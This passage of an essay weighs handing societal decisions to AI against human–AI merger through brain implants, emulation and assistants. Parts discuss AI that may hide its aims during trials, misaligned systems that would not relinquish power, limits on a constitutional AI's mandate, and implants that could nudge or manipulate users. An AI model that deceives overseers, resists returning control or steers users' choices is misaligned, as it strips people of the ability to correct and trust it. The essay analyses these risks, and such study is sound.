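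Waiting is better when it raises the chance of alignment by enough to make up for the risk of disaster in the meantime. If that risk is 10 per cent and the chance of alignment is now 80 per cent, waiting has to raise the chance of alignment to at least 89 per cent. The value of a good outcome does not affect this threshold. If digital minds made that outcome a billion times more valuable, the expected value of both options would grow by the same factor. The vast numbers in the essay by Bentham's Bulldog may therefore support a handoff at some point, but they do not support hurrying it.

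The essay's guesses matter a great deal to someone choosing between handing off now and never doing so. They put the value of continued human rule below 1 on this scale, so even an AI with a 1 per cent chance of being aligned would be the better choice. If human rule is instead worth 90, the same 10 per cent risk of disaster reduces its expected value to 81, slightly more than that of handing off now. The essay avoids recommending a reckless gamble because it requires strong evidence of alignment.

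The result also depends on how bad a misaligned ruler would be. If its rule is valued at minus 50, because it could keep people or digital minds in misery, the value of acting now falls to 70, and waiting is better even with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. But waiting may not make AI safer. If companies spend the ten years building more capable systems instead of learning how to examine them, the later system might be better at hiding its aims. If the chance of alignment were then 75 per cent, waiting in the starting case would be worth only 67.5. A society that wants to delay therefore has to control what happens during the delay.

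### Partial transfers and the return of power

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a range of options between treating AI as a possible enemy and deferring to it completely. People could defer on one task at a time, or keep weak controls that would catch some kinds of misalignment. The consultation period that Bentham's Bulldog proposes is another intermediate option, which would let people compare an AI's advice with what happened when they followed or ignored it.

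A trial during which people can still stop an AI can show whether it makes good decisions, but not how it would behave once they could no longer stop it. A long and successful trial is therefore better evidence of the AI's competence than of its trustworthiness.

Nardo (2026), in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, suggests giving the AI a temporary job with minimal goals, such as ending the immediate danger from hostile AI, preventing coups and protecting public debate from manipulation. It would use conservative means, staying near human intelligence and avoiding extreme industrial growth. Decisions about settling space or remaking society would wait until the AI understood human values better. In the meantime, people would have plenty of work advising the AI on subjects it had not mastered and explaining what they value.

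The AI might then hand power back because it had finished its job or concluded that the transfer was a mistake. It might also do so if it needed to become more capable to continue but couldn't guarantee that it would stay trustworthy, or if it discovered that it was misaligned but was still honest enough to say so. Nardo considers a return likely enough that people should not dismantle their own institutions during the handoff.

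Keeping the institutions may not be enough to make a return to human decision-making possible, as one commenter pointed out. Officials who only review an AI's proposals may lose the ability to devise a policy, decide under pressure and carry it through. Nobody would notice the loss while the AI performed well, and paying people to practise would look wasteful. A government that wanted to be able to return could run whole departments without AI for several weeks each year and accept worse service during that time.

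The earlier calculation can be used to estimate roughly what a right of return is worth. In the starting case there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is misaligned. Suppose that in half of those cases it has the wrong priorities but would step down when told to, and people would then return to human rule, worth 90. This adds nine points to handing off now, for a total of 89, but only about two to waiting, for a total of 87.5, so handing off now would be better. If only a tenth of misaligned systems would step down, waiting is still better, by about 86 to 82.

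A right of return therefore protects people well against an AI that is honest but has the wrong plans, and hardly at all against one that has been deceiving them. In Kokotajlo's terms, it makes a decision-handoff safer as long as there has been no trust-handoff. Unless people retain some way of enforcing the right, they depend on the AI to honor it.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, defines a more permanent arrangement to test it. A superintelligent system would hold a constitutional role in one area, such as checking compliance with treaties or watching for threats to human survival. National and local governments would keep all other powers. Human institutions could restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and its mandate would end unless they renewed it periodically. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the weaknesses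 the analysis finds do not depend on the AI being treacherous.

One weakness is that the limits tend to expand, in three ways that need different remedies. Parliaments that see the system succeed may vote it more powers, each time democratically, so the constitution would have to make this difficult. A pandemic or financial crash may lead the system to act outside its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it worked, so emergency rules have to exist beforehand. Most problems also overlap, so someone independent has to decide where the mandate ends.

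Human institutions have struggled with such limits even when no party was much cleverer than the others. Republican Rome let the Senate appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but he lived among people who expected him to go and could punish him if he stayed. The European Union lets national parliaments object when a proposed law would take over matters best left to them. Twelve did so in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew its proposal, but it cited a lack of political support and could legally have continued.

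Several AI systems that check one another would remove the danger of relying on a single one, and Rost thinks careful design might solve both this problem and the expanding mandate. Two other problems would remain. People may be unable to follow the system's reasons even with full access to them, and the power to overrule it is of little use if nobody can tell when to use it. When an institution explains itself badly, a committee can normally still question it, or its leaders can be replaced. With a superintelligent system, these checks could fail together, because each depends on someone who can judge the system's work independently.

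Rost suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results. Verifying a disarmament treaty might qualify, since inspectors can count the missiles. Setting a society's goals would not, because the system could influence both the results and the standards by which people judge them.

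## What merging with AI would involve

People who want humans to keep making the most important decisions could try to make humans more capable. Three forms of merger might do this, and they are at very different stages. Anyone with a phone can already rely on an AI assistant. About a hundred people worldwide have received an implanted brain–computer interface in clinical trials, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). Nobody has yet built a computer model that reproduces everything a fruit fly's brain does, let alone a person's.

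### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can detect its spikes as tiny changes in voltage. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, makes an implant that replaces a coin-sized piece of skull. A surgical robot inserts its flexible threads, which carry about 1,000 electrodes, a few millimetres into the part of the brain that controls movement. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, or about 86 million for each electrode. A person can still use the implant to control a cursor because every movement involves many neurons, and a small sample shows roughly what the rest are doing.

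The implant sends its measurements wirelessly to a computer, where a program called a decoder turns them into commands. A paralysed user trains the decoder by trying to move a hand towards targets on a screen, and the program learns which signals accompany which movements. In a simplified example, one neuron fires 40 times a second when the user tries to move right and 10 times when the user tries to move left, while a second neuron does the reverse. If the first fires 35 times and the second 12, the decoder moves the cursor right. A real decoder weighs hundreds of such signals.

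Other decoders produce text. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an experiment in which two people tried to move their paralysed fingers and an AI model predicted which keys they meant to press. One of them typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Speech decoders use brain signals for the lips, tongue and larynx to estimate which sounds the user is trying to make, and a language model picks the most likely words.

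AI models can also reduce how often users have to recalibrate the decoder as their brain signals drift from day to day. Neuralink's participants have produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings, but much of this material went unused because nobody had labelled it, according to Łysoń (2026) in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. The company has now used it to train a model that finds stable patterns in the drifting signals. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Neuralink says that calibration fell from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week for some users. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that a model trained on one participant beat another participant's existing decoder after engineers adjusted only 1 per cent of the model. If this works for other people, new users could start with a decoder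 that needs little training.

As decoders get better at prediction, more of the output comes from the AI. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a word may be active in the brain because the user is reading it, imagining it or deciding not to say it. The user therefore has to select and confirm what counts as their own statement, and extra electrodes do little to speed that up.

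### What implants have achieved

Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and speaks through an implant developed at the University of California, Davis. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he used it independently for about 3,800 hours over two years and works full time.

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own figures, reports typing speeds of up to 40 words a minute. In October Neuralink announced a cursor-control record of 11.32 bits a second. The best of three patients in a 2017 Stanford study reached 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

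In Neuralink's first patient, threads pulled out of the brain and left only 10 to 15 per cent of the electrodes working. Neuralink says that after it made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, and that it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events. These figures come from the company and cover a small group, all of whom have had the implant for less than three years. Scar tissue can also weaken the signal over time, and any brain surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection.

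On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the FDA has not approved the implant, which remains experimental. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last.

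Its competitors balance signal quality and risk differently. Synchron passes its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but keeps the electrodes further from the neurons. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that Precision has combined recordings from 70 patients into one reference map. Most of those patients had the film in place only briefly, during surgery.

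All these results come from patients, for whom even slow communication may be a great improvement. Healthy people have much less to gain. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second, so the record-breaking implant would require brain surgery to give them a slightly faster cursor. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe, but those implants would need to do far more than move a cursor.

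### Writing to the brain

An implant that only reads brain signals is an input device, like a keyboard. A closer merger would also need AI to send information into the brain, which is harder. A decoder can use any pattern of brain activity that predicts what the user wants, even if nobody understands the pattern. To send information in, engineers must know which pattern would mean something to that particular person, and then produce it. Electrodes are imprecise because their current activates many nearby neurons at once, regardless of what those neurons do.

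The most successful devices that write to the brain send simple signals to a sense it already knows how to use. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses at about 20 points in the inner ear. Restoring sight has been harder. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, wrote that after decades of work, everyone with a retinal implant was still legally blind. The following year, in a trial of a newer implant called PRIMA, eyesight improved in 26 of the 32 people tested after a year, and many could read letters again. But these devices deliver sensations, and an official who wants to learn the contents of five highway bids through an implant would need one that delivers knowledge.

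Jiang doubts that anyone could upload a physical skill. One pianist's brain activity would be useless to another person unless it matched that person's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge to the brain, which nobody has demonstrated. That ability would matter more for government than uploading physical skills.

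A patent granted to Neuralink on 17 November 2026 describes a different approach. According to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026), technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the brain, where they would form their own connections. A camera or electrodes would read the new neurons, and light would write to them. This could avoid the damage that threads cause, but a patent is not evidence that the device works. Two of the patent's inventors founded another company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old.

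### Merge Labs and ultrasound

Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to read far more of the brain without putting electrodes into it. In January 2026, the company announced US$252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it will collaborate on AI models for the research and expects AI to help interpret what users intend from limited and noisy signals.

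Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes Merge's plan to read brain activity with ultrasound. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. But ultrasound does not detect neurons' electrical spikes. Existing ultrasound methods instead measure blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. That increase takes a second or more, and a cube of human cortex a tenth of a millimetre wide holds dozens of neurons, so these methods are slower and less precise than electrodes. Merge therefore wants to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity detectable by ultrasound.

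The company has not said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy and reports that no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Making enough of the therapy for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might also sit inside the skull, on the membrane around the brain. This approach would spare brain tissue, but the genetic change to neurons might be permanent, while a surgeon can remove an electrode.

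Merge co-founder Alex Blania says the work will probably take many years. The company intends to begin with medical trials and eventually sell to the general public. Another co-founder, Sumner Norman, argues that the technologies that restore lost functions will later create new ones. He may be right about the hardware, but regulators will ask for much stronger evidence of safety when the user has no illness to treat.

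Some rivals want to avoid surgery. Bridge Neurotech and Butterfly Network announced a partnership in October 2026 to develop an ultrasound device that works through the skull, and Bridge is recruiting for its first human study. In June another company, Aleph, published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain, taken through an intact skull. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) does not report decoding any thoughts. Existing devices that don't need surgery are slow. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second for a headband, against roughly 5 to 6 for a mouse.

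### Ten bits a second

Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", and that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and they think fingers are not the main limit.

The simplest example is a typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Variations in how hard the typist hits the keys do not count, because they do not change the text. Tasks without typing give similar results. A memory champion learned the order of 52 shuffled cards in 12.74 seconds. There are about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so the champion took in 226 bits at about 18 bits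 a second.

The table converts text speeds to bits in the same way, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character. For the AI model, it assumes 100 tokens (pieces of words) per second and four characters per token. For cursor speeds, it counts each correct choice among *N* targets as roughly log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, so someone who correctly picks one square per second from a grid of 1,024 scores about 10 bits per second.

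| Activity or device | Speed | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Headband BCI, cursor | – | 0.3–0.5 |
| Implant, typing by attempted finger movement | 22 words a minute | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, fastest typing | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023 study) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Neuralink, record for cursor control | – | 11.3 |
| Comfortable spoken presentation | 160 words a minute | 13 |
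| One AI model writing text | 4,800 words a minute | 400 |

The cursor figures are hard to compare with the others, or even with each other. An ordinary mouse scores 8 to 10 bits a second by Neuralink's account and 5 to 6 in the headband study. Zheng and Meister also list 39 bits a second for natural speech, from a study that adjusted less for how predictable language is. Differences of two or three times may come from the method, but the gap between a person and an AI model is too large for that. A company can also run thousands of copies of the model at once.

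Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant in sheep. The test measured how much the recordings revealed about sounds that researchers played to the animals. It shows how much information the device can carry, whereas the figures for people show how fast somebody can express something. Angle, the company's chief executive, puts human perception and behaviour consistently below 50 bits a second in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, and adds that this seems to upend the idea of BCIs as a route to transcendence.

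The official choosing among five highway bids can name the winner aloud in a second, since the choice carries only log<sub>2</sub> 5, or 2.3 bits. But if each bid runs to 300 pages of 400 words, reading all five at 250 words a minute takes 40 hours. An implant that transmitted the choice a thousand times faster would save less than a second. To keep pace with AI, the official would have to understand the bids faster, and no existing device helps with that.

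The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei calls the estimate "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Jiang notes that all the measurements come from people using natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. Sending a mental picture of a road junction directly might well be faster than describing it in words. But nobody has measured this faster stream, and governing consists largely of deliberate choices, for which the estimate is strongest.

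AI agents get around the limit in another way. Tesla Mag reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial can think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent carries it out on the computer. A ten-word command contains about 50 bits, but the agent may make thousands of choices to fulfil it. This gives somebody who can't speak or type a great deal of power, but it is ordinary delegation, which anyone who can speak can do with a microphone.

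### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation requires a scan that captures everything important about a particular brain, a model of how the scanned parts behave, and a computer able to run the model.

To make a scan, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, released in 2025, has about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has around half a million times as many. One cubic millimetre of human cortex has produced 1.4 petabytes of images, and a whole brain is more than a million times larger. Correcting the software's mistakes in the female fly's map took roughly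 33 person-years. At the same rate, a human brain would take 20 million person-years, so this route depends on better AI.

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but much less about how strongly they affect one another or how hormones change their behaviour. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain from its map, treating every neuron as the same simple unit. When they switched on the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons the fly needs to start feeding. This suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal, at least for simple reflexes. But the model does not learn, and it covers only a few of a fly's behaviours. Researchers have simulated much larger networks, including a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons in 2025. They built that cortex from data on many mice, so it is not a copy of any individual's.

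The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the requirement for a human brain at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second if modelling spikes and connections is enough, which the largest supercomputers can now manage. The figure rises to 10<sup>22</sup> if the model must also reproduce electrical activity inside each neuron, and to 10<sup>25</sup> if it must include the cell's chemistry as well. Storage is a smaller problem at the simplest level, since Zheng and Meister calculate that about 50 terabytes could record the strength of every connection.

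Experts disagree about whether a brain scan could ever contain enough information for an emulation. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, the median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to emulate it. The median dates for success were about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The neuroscientists may have underestimated how much AI will speed up research, but no AI can recover information that the preservation process has destroyed.

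If emulation worked, it would be the only one of the three routes that would clearly exceed the limit of 10 bits a second. An emulated official running a thousand times faster than a brain could read the highway bids in under three minutes and connect to other software without electrodes. But present scanning methods destroy the brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person or a new one with the same memories.

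### An assistant as part of the mind

On one philosophical view, people have long been merging with their tools. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up. In their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

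"The Extended Mind" does not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. An AI assistant on a phone can meet the first two conditions, and many users may come to trust it automatically. The last condition is harder to meet, because the assistant produces sentences the user has never seen. An assistant that retrieves an official's own notes on past road contracts would therefore qualify easily, whereas one that forms a new judgement about the bids is more like a colleague. Critics of the idea reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it.

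Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further than Clark and Chalmers by arguing that AI now helps direct people's attention and shape their reasoning, so it should count as a component of the self that people and AI regulate together. In their scheme, people set goals and judge values while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives. They warn of "cognitive surrender", in which the person stops judging and accepts what the AI produces.

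The extended mind is a difficult standard to use for merger, because the automatic trust that makes Otto's notebook part of his mind would be automation bias in an official reviewing an AI's ranking. Otto's trust is reasonable because he wrote the entries himself, whereas the company behind an AI assistant can change the assistant's behaviour overnight. To act as one agent, a person and an AI would need some trust of this kind, but the person must also be able to notice when the AI is wrong.

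Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person's decisions track the AI's over time, or how far the person's conclusions depart from its suggestions. Close agreement would not show who was influencing whom, since the assistant may have learned the official's preferences or the official may have stopped thinking independently. A ministry could test this by asking officials to rank some bids before they see the assistant's ranking, and by occasionally giving them a ranking with a deliberate mistake.

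## Whether merger would keep humans in control

The best-known advocates of merger as a safety measure are Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Altman argued in 2017 that joining with AI was better than competing with it, and that the merger had already begun because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. The same year, Musk told a conference in Dubai that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", "particularly output" (Fortune, 2017). He suggested that a fast interface to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", according to Teslarati. The control problem is how to keep powerful AI doing what people intend, and the usefulness problem is what people would still be good for.

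Both men have since repeated the case more cautiously. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Elon Musk*, Musk said faster output could better align "collective human will" with AI, but he would not call it a panacea. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly" and that at least some people would probably "plug in". Others stress competition. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 conference that people would hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in, according to a quotation posted by the forum contributor caltrek in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*.

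The argument has four premises:

1. AI will surpass people who rely on their brains alone.
2. People fall behind largely because they exchange information with machines too slowly.
3. A faster link between brain and machine would close the gap.
4. The joined system would keep pursuing human goals.

If all four premises are true, merger keeps humans in control. Musk's version needs all four. Altman's depends mainly on premises 1 and 4, because he wants merger to prevent conflict between humans and AI, which it could do even if humans remained slower.

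Critics of merger seldom dispute premise 1. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk calls it obvious that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin". AI already outperforms people at many tasks. It is still worse than researchers at judging safety research, but the argument requires only that such gaps eventually close.

### Whether slow communication holds people back

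Musk compares a person dealing with advanced AI to a tree, which communicates very little even to someone who wants to make it happy. He estimates that people communicate less than one bit per second on average, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens in a day.

That estimate counts against premise 2. A fast typist, at about 10 bits a second, could send 86,400 bits in under two and a half hours. Someone who sends less than that in a day leaves the existing link idle most of the time, so its speed can't be their main constraint.

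The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The human eye can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large region of the brain is devoted to interpreting them. Sending the brain more data would do little to speed up thought unless the machinery that interprets it also improved. That machinery is most of the brain, so people would need a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom considers another name for human-level AI. Anyone who had built one could run it outside the body, without surgery.

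The speed figures support him on input. By the conversion used earlier for typing, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 20 bits a second. The eye could deliver some 500,000 times as much, so it doesn't limit reading speed. A researcher interviewed in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* likewise says that people can see and read text much faster than they can understand it. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, mdserruya compares humans with bonobos, whose eyes, ears and hands carry about as much information as ours, and argues that because the difference lies in how our brains are organised, even a perfect implant would not give a bonobo a human mind.

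Musk is more concerned with output, where the evidence is less clear. Paradromics explains that Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles rich signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which reduces them to the few bits a decision needs. Coordinating the joints takes about 465 bits a second, so a fast implant could move a robotic arm more smoothly, but it would not help the user decide where to move it. Faster output would help with decisions only if the brain contains a faster stream of plans that no one has yet measured, a possibility Jiang does not rule out. Musk accepts that slow speech may be useful because it forces people to work out what is essential, and he expects faster communication to be more verbose.

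Premise 3 is doubtful even on Musk's own numbers. He thinks an interface could raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, perhaps more, and imagines AI communicating at terabits a second. Six orders of magnitude would take a person from 10 bits a second to 10 million, but an AI at one terabit a second would still be 100,000 times faster. In the same 2024 interview, he suggested that implants might reach a megabit a second within five years. Neuralink's record of October 2026 would have to rise almost 90,000-fold to reach that rate.

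It is also unclear whether the person would gain the ability at all. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) describe a common distinction between enhancements, which change how someone's mind works, and tools such as calculators, which do the work for them. An implanted AI that analyses the bids and announces a winner does the same job for the official as a phone could. On the extended-mind view, the official and the AI might count as one thinker, but there would still be a gap between the official's understanding and the AI's.

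### Competing with AI that has no human part

A joined system would also have to compete with AI that never waits for a person. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models this using a person's capacity for genuine consent, the ability to make decisions that are truly their own. Let *H* be the brain's processing capacity and *F* the information that passes between brain and machine. *F* cannot exceed *H* because the brain has to process everything that passes. If consent depends only on *H* and *F*, it has a fixed ceiling however powerful the attached machine becomes. In the model, AI improves exponentially at a rate *k* and eventually passes any such ceiling.

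Raising the ceiling on human capability gives people only a little more time before AI reaches it. If an interface multiplies the ceiling by *m* and AI capability grows exponentially at rate *k* per year, AI needs an extra ln(*m*)/*k* years to reach it. If AI capability doubles every year, raising the ceiling tenfold adds 3.3 years and raising it a hundredfold adds 6.6.

Kitamura proposes adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, because their processing counts as the user's own in the model. This follows from the assumption that living tissue can consent on a person's behalf and a chip can't. Supporters of the extended mind would reject that assumption. The technology is also far from ready. According to mdserruya, current organoid experiments rely on a computer to encode the input and decode the output, and the learning takes place in the decoder.

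Speed creates a similar problem. In the invented example below, an AI completes a task in 1,000 steps. The joined system takes the same steps but stops once for ten minutes to consult its human half.

| AI speed | AI alone | Joined system | How much slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step a second | 1,000 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 1.6 times |
| 10 steps a second | 100 seconds | 700 seconds | 7 times |
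| 100 steps a second | 10 seconds | 610 seconds | 61 times |

An implant that cut the consultation to one minute would reduce the last figure to 7 times, but the figure would rise again once the AI became another ten times faster. Owners of joined systems could avoid the delay only by consulting the human half less often, and competition would push them to do so.

Supporters can reply that people contribute something other than speed, such as judgement or common sense. For years, strong chess players working with computers beat computers playing alone. But this advantage lasts only while people know something the machine doesn't. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was better at the task than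 the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. None of the experiments tested a brain implant, but a faster connection between an AI and a less accurate person is unlikely to reverse the pattern.

The Nation (2026) reports Musk's claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 per cent of all intelligence on Earth. The human share of decisions could shrink as fast. If a person and an AI each make 100 decisions a day, and the AI's daily total doubles every year, the person makes 3 per cent of their combined decisions after five years and 0.1 per cent after ten.

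A small share can be enough for control. A prime minister makes a tiny fraction of a government's decisions but can still direct it, because they can take up any question, hear from rival advisers and dismiss officials. But in a joined system, the AI half would choose which questions reached the human half and how to describe them. The person would be more like Kokotajlo's child king, with the AI half as the vizier.

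A law could ban AI that has no human part, or limit how capable it may become. Merged systems would then have time to consult their human parts, but people would stay in charge because of the law rather than the merger.

### Whose goals the joined system would pursue

Musk has a theory of why premise 4 might hold. He divides the mind into the limbic system, which supplies simple drives, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. The cortex is much smarter, yet much of its activity goes toward satisfying the limbic system. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that already serves the other two. A far more intelligent AI layer might do the same, with people as its "source of will".

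The analogy shows that a smarter system can serve a simpler one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, whereas a company trains the AI layer and can replace it. Musk's main example, that the cortex devotes enormous effort to sex that has nothing to do with having children, is also less reassuring than he suggests. The sex drive evolved because it led to children, and the cortex learned to satisfy the drive without producing them. An AI that tried to please the limbic system could likewise supply endless pleasure and neglect everything the person would want on reflection.

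Altman's essay contains similar evidence. He cites addictive feeds as a sign that the merge has begun, and admits that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. In those cases people and software were already closely joined, and people often ended up serving the software's goals instead of their own.

An interface could also shift decisions without visible persuasion. OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" for people with brain interfaces, which means estimating what they want from an unclear signal. Suppose an official is deciding whether to reject a bid, and the recorded signal is 1.5 times as likely if the official means "reject" than if they mean "approve". The decoder combines this with a prediction from the official's past behaviour, which makes "approve" four times as likely as "reject" before the signal is counted. The odds for "approve" are then 4 divided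 by 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the system approves the bid even though the signal favoured "reject".

Better electrodes would reduce this danger. If the signal were 19 times as likely when the official meant "reject" as when they meant "approve", the same decoder would give "approve" only a 17 per cent chance. Asking the official to confirm would also help, though it would slow the process. But whoever sets the prediction can still influence every unclear case, and the official may remember the result as their own choice.

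There is a serious case that joining humans and AI more closely makes AI safer. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that their scheme, in which a person and an AI regulate each other, would align AI better than restraining it as an outside system. An AI with access to brain signals might detect that a plan disturbs someone before they can explain why, which would give it better information about human values than written instructions do.

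Information about a user's values helps the user only if the AI aims to respect those values. An unaligned system could use the same signals to learn when the user is tired, frightened or easy to persuade. Gutoreva and colleagues themselves warn that AI shapes what people notice before they start to deliberate, where ordinary oversight cannot reach. If the interface could also write to the brain, it might alter the feelings the person uses to judge the AI. Merger therefore makes an aligned system more helpful but an unaligned one more dangerous, so premise 4 assumes the alignment that merger was supposed to provide.

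The company behind the AI may have aims of its own. Erler and Müller point out that makers could program such devices to nudge users towards the makers' interests, and that outsiders could hijack them. Mint's *From Musk to Meta* raises particular concern about implants from advertising companies, which would have a strong incentive to mine users' data.

Even a faithful implant would convey only its user's goals. CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By "Combined Will Of The People"* (2020) quotes Musk's hope that the "combined will of the people of Earth" will control the future. That would require implants for a large part of humanity, and he expects hundreds of millions of people to have them within a couple of decades. Reaching just 200 million in 20 years would take more than 27,000 operations a day. Until implants were that common, merger would mainly amplify the will of those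 who got one early. Even once everyone had one, people would still disagree about issues such as taxes, so somebody would have to design a way of combining their wishes.

### Whether the person would survive

If merger replaced the people who chose it, humans would not have stayed in control. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this worry in *Artificial You* (2019). Many supporters of merger think a person is a pattern of information that could continue in another material. But enhancement is meant to change the pattern, and nobody can say how much change a person survives. Someone who tries to merge with AI might therefore die and leave behind a different being with the same memories.

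Musk holds a strong form of the pattern view. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if a machine painlessly disintegrated someone and reassembled them a moment later, the loss of the first body would be irrelevant as long as no information was lost. The standard objection is that the machine could use the same information to assemble two people. Both would remember the same childhood, but they would lead separate lives, so they could not both be the original. If the machine assembled only one person, it seems odd that this person should be the original merely because the machine did not make a second.

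David Chalmers offered a more gradual route in a 2010 paper on the singularity. Each month for 100 months, a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of a person's brain with circuits that do exactly the same job. If the person survives each small change, they survive the whole process, although no living brain tissue remains. People already survive the gradual replacement of most of the matter in their bodies.

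Small changes can still add up to a large one, as when a heap of sand is removed grain by grain. Schneider also doubts that anyone knows whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, the patient's experience might fade while the patient kept insisting that all was well. Chalmers finds this implausible because the patient would be badly wrong about their own experience without any fault in their reasoning.

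Another reason his argument fits merger poorly is that it depends on each new part doing exactly what the old one did, whereas merger is supposed to add abilities the brain never had. Growing up is a closer comparison. A person of fifty thinks very differently from the child they were at five, and most people believe the child survived. A person might survive slow enhancement in the same way, particularly if they could stop or reverse it.

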